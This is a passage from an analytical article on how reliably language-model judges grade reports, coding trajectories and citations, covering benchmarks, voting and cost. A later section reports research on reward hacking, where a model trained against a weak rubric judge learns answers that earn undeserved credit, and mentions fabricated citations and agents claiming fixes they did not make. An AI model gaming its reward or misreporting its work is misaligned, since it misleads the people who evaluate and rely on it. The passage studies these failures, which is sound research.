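The coding items are closer to a check on evidence. A trajectory includes the results the agent's tools returned, and the annotators had to label what the agent did, not what it said it would do. In the Tools category, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 59.2. But coding trajectories are about seven times as long as the reports, so their length may explain the lower scores.

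### How the judges scored

The table gives balanced accuracy for nine of the 18 judges. The researchers ran the proprietary models in April and May 2026, so the table doesn't include newer ones.

| Judge | Reports, overall | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts | Coding, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **94.7** | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 84.3 |
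| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 91.0 | **89.4** |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 91.7 | 90.6 | 83.9 | 86.3 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 91.9 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
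| Human reference | 94.5 | | | | | 90.5 |

Most small models do well on reports. Qwen3.5-9B scores only 6.6 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it makes about 12 errors per 100 verdicts, compared with about 5 for Gemini. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, an older model that does little better than guessing. The small models fall much further behind on coding.

Logic, which covers chains of reasoning and implied conditions, was the lowest-scoring report category for 12 of the 17 judges other than Llama. GPT-5.4 scores nine points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on Logic, but the two are within a point of each other on Format and Numbers. For a developer choosing between them, it matters which kind of criterion makes up most of their rubric.

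Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to match people on reports, but the human score is a poor basis for comparison because it averages the two groups that labelled the data. On coding, the hired team scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2, so GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group and clearly worse than the hired team.

The gold labels also come from these same groups. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, whichever way the researchers settle it. The groups disagreed on 9.56% of items, so their average plain accuracy had to be:

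$$1 - \frac{0.0956}{2} = 95.2\%$$

If both groups made the same mistake, that mistake became the gold label, and a judge that gave the correct answer lost credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result means it agrees with the final labels about as often as the people who produced them do. The result doesn't show how often either would agree with an independent expert.

Small differences between judges also mean little, because the sampling error is, by a rough calculation, about one point either way for the best report scores and three points for the best coding scores.

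Some judges graded reports written by closely related models, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote one set and OpenAI's research agent wrote another. To see whether this mattered, Peng and colleagues ranked the judges separately on these reports and on reports they had generated with MiniMax and Kimi models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. Similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the report is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but it could still move a judge up or down a few places.

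### Passing too much and demanding too much

Peng and colleagues read through wrong verdicts and found two recurring patterns. In one, partial satisfaction, the judge passes work that meets only part of the criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row about a study to give the study's title, its F-test (a statistical test) and its treatment of industry diversification. The row instead gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, but Qwen3.5-27B passed it, apparently because the row existed and contained a lot of relevant information.

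Requirement expansion is the opposite mistake: the judge adds a condition that isn't in the criterion. One report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, and the annotators decided this met the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it because the report hadn't explicitly called the filters a necessary safeguard.

Partial satisfaction corresponds to a false acceptance in citation checking, and requirement expansion to a false alarm. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to accept near-matches in reports, which resembles Verma's finding that models accepted topical overlap as support. Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter about facts and formatting.

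On coding, GPT-5.4 became the strict judge, often treating optional steps as required, while Claude Opus 4.7 became more lenient. So a judge that is strict on one kind of work may not be strict on another.

### Changing the prompt

The researchers tested several changes to the procedure on a fixed 20% of the items, using six judges that did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the change in overall score, in points, compared with the standard prompt in the first four columns and with a single verdict in the last two.

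| Judge | Looser prompt, reports | Looser prompt, coding | Stricter prompt, reports | Stricter prompt, coding | Five votes, reports | Five votes, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −9.2 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −8.1 | −2.5 | −1.0 | +1.1 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −4.1 | −2.9 | −4.6 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
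| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 | +8.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | −5.2 | +0.4 | +11.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 |

The coding scores are sensitive to single verdicts. The subset has about 169 coding items, and the agent failed to meet the criterion in only about 29 of them. If those 29 are spread evenly across categories, about three are in Planning, and changing the verdict on one of those three would move the overall score by 4 points. On reports, changing one verdict moves the overall score by at most half a point.

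The looser prompt tells the judge to accept equivalent wording, and the stricter one allows a yes only when the output meets the criterion explicitly and completely. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The large gains for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B on coding fit this conclusion, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models on both kinds of work, lost 9.2 points with the same instruction.

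How lenient or strict a judge is to begin with may matter as much as how capable it is. A stricter prompt should reduce wrong passes and increase wrong rejections, so it would help a lenient judge and harm one that was already strict. That could explain why the stricter prompt helped GPT-OSS-120B on coding and hurt it on reports. Testing this would require separate rates for the two kinds of error, which balanced accuracy combines.

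### Several criteria in one call

Checking several criteria in one call (batching) saves money because the judge doesn't have to reread the same output for each one. On reports, batching had little effect on accuracy. With four criteria per call, the six judges' scores changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points. Five of the six did worse with three criteria per call than with four, which is hard to explain if each extra criterion divides the judge's attention further.

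Batching sharply lowered judges' scores on coding. With four criteria per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 31 points and GPT-OSS-120B lost 15. The sample is small, but losses this large and this common are unlikely to be chance. The evidence for each criterion may be scattered across a long trajectory, so the judge has to do several searches at once.

Other studies suggest that batching is riskier with a weak judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on answers to medical and scientific questions. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made Qwen2.5-3B, a very small judge, answer yes more often, especially to criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B's answers changed much less. The gold labels came from a vote of three larger models, so the accuracy figures measure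 agreement with those models, not with people.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, against human labels on nine datasets. Accuracy differed significantly between judging criteria separately and judging the whole rubric at once in only 2 of the 27 comparisons. The material included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, so these results don't contradict the losses on long trajectories. Batching looks like a reasonable saving for a capable judge and a report of ordinary length.

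### Asking the same judge again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same item when its output involves random sampling. Peng and colleagues ran each of the six judges nine times and took the majority verdict from three, five, seven or nine runs. On coding, using five runs improved results by up to 4.3 points. On reports, the gain never exceeded 1.2 points. Most of the improvement came within three to five runs.

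*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a similar benefit. The majority verdict of three runs had higher balanced accuracy than a single run had on average, and turning off random sampling lowered accuracy.

Voting can only help where the judge is usually right. Let *p* be the probability that one call gives the correct verdict on a particular item. If the calls are independent, the probability that the majority of *k* calls is correct, for odd *k*, is:

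$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If a single vote is correct with probability *p* = 0.8, the majority verdict is correct 90% of the time with three votes and 98% with nine. With *p* = 0.3, the majority's chance of being correct falls to 22% with three votes and 10% with nine. If the judge misreads a criterion the same way every time, *p* is close to zero and the majority repeats the mistake.

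GPT-OSS-120B shows the effect on coding. Its score rose by 0.6 points with three votes, then fell to 3.6 points below the single-vote score with nine. On about a fifth of the criteria, it was wrong in most of its nine runs. A single call on one of these was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority of five was right 4.4% of the time. (The figure for nine votes is 0%, but it couldn't be anything else, because the researchers picked out these criteria by their results over the same nine runs.)

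The small gains on reports therefore suggest that most of the judges' errors there are consistent. A developer can test this on items with known answers. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two calls per item are enough to set limits on how much further votes could improve accuracy.

### Asking a different judge

A different model may correctly judge criteria that the first one consistently misjudges. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlap by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. They take this to mean that the errors depend more on the model than on how hard the criterion is.

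The overlap is low, but the errors are not independent. Overlap here means the number of errors two judges share, divided by the number that either makes. If their errors were independent, judges with these scores on reports would overlap by about 4%. The observed overlap is four times that, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between one judge's errors and another's.

A majority vote of the three might not beat Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The vote is wrong whenever at least two judges are wrong. To get that rate, add the error rates that each pair shares, then subtract twice the rate at which all three are wrong together. If every pair has the average overlap, the sum is about 6.2%, and all three are wrong together on between 0 and 1.9% of items. The vote would then be wrong on between 2.4% and 6.2% of items, compared with about 5.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Peng and colleagues tried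 voting only with repeated calls to one judge, so their results don't settle the question.

Newer models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use the formula:

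$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is their average correlation. Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than their average individual accuracy of 92%. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.2 would make Peng and colleagues' three judges equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

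Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing frontier models with small open-weight ones. But the mixed panel scored 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges on the same pairs, because the small models were much less accurate.

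Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from checking a criterion, so the correlation of 0.56 may not apply to RuVerBench. The evidence from Rao and Callison-Burch is closer to RuVerBench's task because their judges applied rubrics. They compared the three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of Jev's apparent errors may not be real, since the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

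Comparing two judges' answers may be more useful for finding doubtful items than for outvoting either judge. With average overlap in their errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would disagree on about 10% of the report items and both be wrong on about 2%. A person who correctly settled every disagreement would cut the error rate from about 5% to 2%, but would not see the errors both judges make.

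## The citation verifier study: judges given the claim and its source

Unlike RuVerBench, two studies from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) gave judges the pages that a report cited. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues used a judge to measure how well research agents cite their sources. In July, Leung and colleagues tested the judges themselves and concluded that checking citations doesn't require the most expensive model.

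### How well agents cite, according to a judge

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a search tool and had them write reports on 130 research questions. For each claim in the reports, a judge checked whether the cited source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model that wrote the report | Links that open | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
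| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 proprietary models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The three open-weight models often failed to produce a cited report.

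The researchers then varied how many tool calls an agent could make. The judge found support for 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations when the limit was two calls, 45.9% when it was ten, and 16.7% when it was 150. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The paper's abstract gives the average fall as about 42%, but this is in percentage points. In relative terms, the rate fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6.

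The drop for GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance. The drop for Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain, because its percentages fit small samples (74.4% at ten calls would be 29 out of 39, and 61.2% at fifty would be 30 out of 49). If those are the real totals, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, where a model that reads more pages more often mixes up which fact came from which page. The parser also ties each link to every uncited sentence before it, which may contribute to the decline if an agent that searches more also writes longer passages between links.

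All the relevance and support figures come from a judge model's verdicts. The researchers checked 50 to 100 of the support verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge, but they don't name it or report its error rates. If the judge often rejected good citations, the table understates how well the agents cite.

### A report with planted errors

Leung and colleagues built their test around the same pipeline. They combined overviews of 25 topics, including Amtrak, sourdough baking and Bhutanese music, into one long report. They then altered about 60% of the claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect, inflating a number or linking to a real page on the wrong topic. The parser turned the report into 624 claim-source pairs.

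For each pair, the judge answers the relevance and support questions in separate calls. For the false Taylor series sentence and its link to the calculus textbook, the correct answers are 1 for relevance and 0 for support.

The support prompt requires a 0 when the facts are contradicted, missing or impossible to verify. The link in this example leads to a whole textbook, so a program that fetched only its front page would leave the judge without the definition. The judge should still answer 0, though it would have no evidence that the sentence is false.

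To make the gold labels, a council of six models judged every pair. A human reviewer checked all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the six disagreed. By these labels, 495 of the 624 sources are relevant (79.3%), but only 115 support their claim (18.4%).

The researchers deliberately kept the second figure low, but their alterations don't fully explain it. If they altered 60% of the pairs, they left about 250 unchanged, and the source supports the claim in at most 115 of those. So in more than half of the unaltered pairs, the source didn't support the claim, which is consistent with what Onweller and colleagues found in agents' reports.

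### Scores and prices

Leung and colleagues publish each judge's cost as a logarithm. The table converts it to a multiple of the cost of GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge, using prices from June 2026.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Relevance κ | Support F1 (95% interval) | Support κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 |
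| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | **0.908** | **0.636** | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | **0.750** (0.68–0.82) | **0.701** |

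More expensive judges did not usually score higher in this study, whereas more expensive settings usually did in REFLECT. GPT-5-mini ranks first on relevance and fourth on support, and it costs about 1/23 as much as Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict 93.6% of the time, more than any other pair of judges, although one costs 14 times as much as the other.

The relevance column of F1 scores is close to useless on its own. A judge that passed every source without reading it would score:

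$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 495}{2 \times 495 + 129} = 0.885$$

Six of the eight judges score lower than that. Kappa is the better measure here. GPT-5-mini still ranks first by kappa, and every judge does much better than a judge that passes everything.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks last on relevance but second on support, which is odd because it read the same pages for both. This is probably because the relevance prompt overlaps with the support question. A judge that took the prompt literally would reject the calculus textbook as irrelevant to the false sentence, which would be an error under the gold label. The low relevance score may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability to judge relevance.

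### Which errors each judge makes

Leung and colleagues show each judge's false acceptance and false alarm rates only in a chart, but the other figures are enough to work them out. If *p* is the share of pairs that should pass, then the share *r* that the judge passes is:

$$r = \frac{p\,(F_1 - \kappa)}{2p\,(1-\kappa) - (F_1 - \kappa)}$$

The share of pairs that a judge rightly passes is F1 × (*r* + *p*) / 2. For GPT-5-mini on relevance, *p* is 0.793, which makes *r* about 0.706. The model therefore passed 441 of the 624 pairs, 425 rightly and 16 wrongly, and rejected 70 relevant sources.

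The next table shows the same calculation for every judge. Its rates match the few that the paper prints, including false alarm rates on support of 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. Drift is in percentage points.

| Judge | Relevance: false acceptances (of 129) | Relevance: false alarms (of 495) | Drift | Support: false acceptances (of 509) | Support: false alarms (of 115) | Drift |
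|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7 (5%) | 123 (25%) | −18.6 | 12 (2%) | 54 (47%) | −6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10 (8%) | 142 (29%) | −21.2 | 49 (10%) | 22 (19%) | +4.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 (12%) | 70 (14%) | −8.7 | 25 (5%) | 38 (33%) | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30 (23%) | 76 (15%) | −7.4 | 71 (14%) | 21 (18%) | +8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 (9%) | 194 (39%) | −29.3 | 53 (10%) | 23 (20%) | +4.8 |
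| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 (5%) | 147 (30%) | −22.4 | 10 (2%) | 52 (45%) | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 (1%) | 228 (46%) | −36.4 | 13 (3%) | 42 (37%) | −4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 (6%) | 111 (22%) | −16.5 | 15 (3%) | 37 (32%) | −3.5 |

On support, every judge had a higher false alarm rate (good citations rejected) than false acceptance rate (bad citations passed). GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected nearly half of the good citations. Judges with similar F1 scores could also make quite different errors. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.710 and 0.708, but Haiku passed twice as many bad citations and rejected far fewer good ones.

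The low false acceptance rates may be partly due to the test material. The judges rejected 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly 100% of the most obvious ones, but they also rejected 82% of all pairs. Many of the alterations directly contradict the source. GPT-5.4 missed a larger share of the bad citations in Verma's legal test, where only the page number was wrong.

### Is a frontier model unnecessary?

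Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that judges perform equally well, especially when all the judges were given the same pairs. Leung and colleagues rely on overlap among the 95% intervals for F1 to argue that no judge is distinguishable from the others on support. Each interval allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually hard pairs, but those pairs would have been hard for every judge. A better comparison of two judges would count only the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong.

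The table above allows that comparison for some judges. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 made 52 errors and GPT-5.4-mini made 92. If they never erred on the same pair, exactly one of them was wrong on 144 pairs, and Opus was wrong on 52 of those. Two equally accurate judges would produce a split that uneven about once in a thousand tries. If they shared some errors, the result would be even less likely. So these two judges differ in accuracy, although their F1 intervals overlap.

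The published figures aren't enough to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6, which made 52 errors, is a more accurate judge than GPT-OSS-120B, which made 66. The gap would be convincing if the two models had about 34 or more errors in common, but not if they had few.

Accuracy on this test also depends heavily on its unusual mix of citations. Only 18% are good, so a judge that rejects too many citations loses little accuracy. The share of good citations was probably much higher in the reports that Onweller and colleagues measured. The next table assumes that 60% of citations are good and that the judges' error rates on support stay the same.

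| Judge | Errors per 100 citations, 18% good | Errors per 100 citations, 60% good | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.3 | 20.5 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 22.9 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.9 | 27.9 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.1 | 21.8 | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.6 | 29.1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 15.3 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 0.85 |
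| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 16.5 | 0.84 |

The three judges that made the most errors on the test would make the fewest on the more ordinary report. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which costs less than twice as much as GPT-OSS-120B, would do best. The false alarm rates come from only 115 good citations, so small differences in the last two columns mean little, but the difference between 15 and 29 errors is not small.

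The gold labels also give two of the eight judges an advantage. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were both on the council that proposed the labels, and each came first on one of the two questions. On 870 of the 1,248 decisions, the council was unanimous and the reviewer confirmed its verdict, so the gold label matches these two models' own earlier votes.

Leung and colleagues reply that a person settled the 378 contested decisions, so these allow a comparison independent of the council. GPT-5-mini still leads on relevance in these decisions, with an F1 of 0.832. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 0.672, and GPT-5.4-mini rises to 0.780 and takes the lead. I would not put much weight on that reversal, because GPT-5.4-mini is the most lenient judge and leniency raises F1 when more of the citations are good.

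Still, the head start helped a cheap model as much as an expensive one, so it can't explain why accuracy doesn't rise with price. The study gives fair evidence that price is a poor guide to choosing a citation judge. But the cheapest judge rejects almost half of the good citations, so the study doesn't show that every cheap judge is good enough. The evidence also comes from a single report on models that were current in spring 2026.

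### The same citations under different judges

How strict or lenient a judge is changes the scores a study reports for agents. Suppose that 80% of an agent's citations are good. At the error rates for support given above, GPT-OSS-120B would pass 43% of the agent's citations, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass 55% and GPT-5.4-mini would pass 68%. The 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues report for proprietary models could therefore be quite different with another judge.

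In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic judges on the same scientific answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the judge. Much of the difference came from false alarms. On a separate set of human-labelled claim-source pairs, the strictest judge recognised only 25% of the good citations, while the most lenient recognised 90%. When one judge flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

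Three of those judges returned a continuous score, which allowed a fairer comparison. Goo and colleagues calculated how often each judge scored a randomly chosen good citation above a randomly chosen bad one. The rate was 88% for a small model with 3 billion parameters, 90% for a classifier and 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The three were about equally good at distinguishing good citations from bad ones and differed mainly in the cutoff they used between the two.

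A developer can move that line by choosing a threshold on labelled examples, but the examples have to be as hard as the real errors. One threshold caught 90% of bad citations when the wrong passage was easy to rule out, but only 37% when the passage was on the right topic and people had labelled the claims as unsupported by it. The PwC judges answer only 1 or 0, so a developer would have to change the prompt instead of setting a threshold.

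### What a judge's errors teach a model

Developers already train research agents on such verdicts. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for how fully the cited text supports it, and scores relevance separately. Both scores contribute to the agent's reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for citing every document needed to reach the answer. The reward includes a penalty for irrelevant citations, because an agent could otherwise cite everything it retrieved.

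A common training method has the model write several answers to the same question, and then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the judge's errors strike at random, they weaken this signal without turning it around. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the factor by which the signal shrinks, which is the same as for a gap between two agents' pass rates:

$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false alarm rate}$$

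With the rates on support above, *J* is 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight because undeserved rewards that every member of the group is equally likely to get raise the group's average and cancel out.

Experiments with artificial noise suggest that training can tolerate many verifier errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score on programming tests was 0.892 when the false-alarm and false-acceptance rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. It fell to 0.781 when both were 50%, where the verdict carries no information. With 50% false alarms and 5% false acceptances, the score was 0.896. With those rates swapped, it was 0.878. Most of these figures come from a single run, and the paper draws no general conclusion about which error is worse.

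Real judges make systematic errors, though. If a judge reliably passes a certain kind of bad answer, the model being trained can learn to produce it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately with a weak judge and a stronger one. The model answered medical and science questions, and the judge marked each answer against a rubric.

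The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge in the PwC study. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The reference for these error rates was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in the training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and counted how many of them all three panel judges rejected:

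| Training judge | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the model was trained with the weak judge, its reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. HealthBench, an outside medical test, confirmed that the model had got worse. Its HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its earlier gain. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached about 0.32 and stayed there. Larger models trained with the weak judge showed the same rise in undeserved credits.

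This contradicts the interpretation of the PwC study that the choice of judge hardly matters, but it fits the finding about price. One of the cheapest judges remained reliable throughout training, at least for medical and science rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test citations, where GPT-OSS-120B has a different weakness.

The judges gave undeserved credit in ways that anyone who checks citations would recognize. Sometimes the answer met a requirement only in part, as in RuVerBench, and sometimes the judge inferred a statement that the answer never made. In 21% of cases, the judge had checked only that the answer was on the right topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A citation judge that checked only the topic would train an agent to attach any page on the right subject.

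Nobody in these studies trained an agent with an overly strict citation judge, so we can only infer its effect. The formula for *J* implies that random false alarms would only slow learning, while systematic ones would change what the agent learns. For example, stating George Harrison's age from a source that gives his birth date requires a subtraction. If the judge always rejects such claims, the agent would get more reward for copying the date and would gradually stop drawing conclusions from what it reads. It might also cite less, though *DR Tulu* has the judge check whether each uncited claim needs a source, which may guard against this.

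The training judge's reward keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers every 20 steps and tracks how far the training judge overrates them. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write those same answers without it. In training with the weak judge, that likelihood stopped rising at about the time the panel's score peaked.

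A more accurate judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. When the three-model panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid.

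Citation rewards can have the same gap if they favour the number of sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preference model was given only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of models with post-training 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Those models also invented far more of their citations when a prompt asked for sources, though the study couldn't show that a reward had caused this.

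## DeepFact and other judges that search for evidence themselves

The judges in the PwC studies could compare a claim only with the page the report cited, which isn't always enough to verify it. For example, a 2011 study supports the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, which covers more conditions than the 2011 study's serious events, so the claim is now doubtful. Even a very capable judge should pass the claim if it reads only the 2011 study.

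*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found this claim labelled as true in SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims. The paper points out that citation checks also skip every uncited claim.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap in trajectories. An agent may report that it fixed a bug, and its trajectory may read as if it did, but the judge has to run the code to know whether the bug is fixed.

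### From claim to verdict

A tool-using judge can search, open pages or run checks before it gives a verdict. DeepFact-Eval, the judge that Huang and colleagues built, works through a report in five steps:

1. It takes one sentence at a time and reads the whole report to work out what the sentence refers to.
2. It writes up to five Google searches, chosen to cover the subject broadly.
3. It opens the documents it finds, and a cheaper model summarises each one.
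4. It asks each document follow-up questions about details that a summary might leave out, such as a number or a condition.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it can search once more. Then it gives a verdict and a written rationale.

A sentence counts as supported only if at least one source confirms every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. This is close to checking whether the claim is true, so the false sentence about the Taylor series would fail even if it cited the student's notes.

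Older automatic fact-checkers split each sentence into small facts and judge them mostly from search snippets. That suits a claim about a birth date, which a snippet often contains word for word, but a claim in a research report may depend on a table in one paper and a caveat in another.

### How often specialists were right

Testing such a judge requires gold labels, which usually come from experts. Huang and colleagues first tested the experts, recruiting doctoral students who had published in the field they were checking. Each student proposed six research questions, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that it drew on only five students.

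The researchers hid 143 claims whose answers they already knew, called "micro-golds", among the other claims. They made 120 of these by altering a real sentence from the report to make it wrong. One alteration swapped two papers, so each got credit for the other's finding. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 micro-golds were narrow claims they had confirmed against the cited source.

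Working alone, the specialists were right on 87 of the 143 micro-golds (60.8%). They knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

This is a poor result. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because most of the micro-golds were wrong by design. The specialists misjudged 56 claims, and at most 23 of those can be correct claims that they rejected, so they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors (28%) and possibly as many as 56 (47%).

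Fatigue probably explains part of this. In a pilot, the researchers found that attention declined over long sessions and that a single difficult claim could take hours. They also found that a small mismatch in expertise, even between two topics within language-model research, made checking slower and less reliable. Adding a second expert may not help much, because someone slightly outside the subject tends to defer to the first.

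### Audit-then-Score

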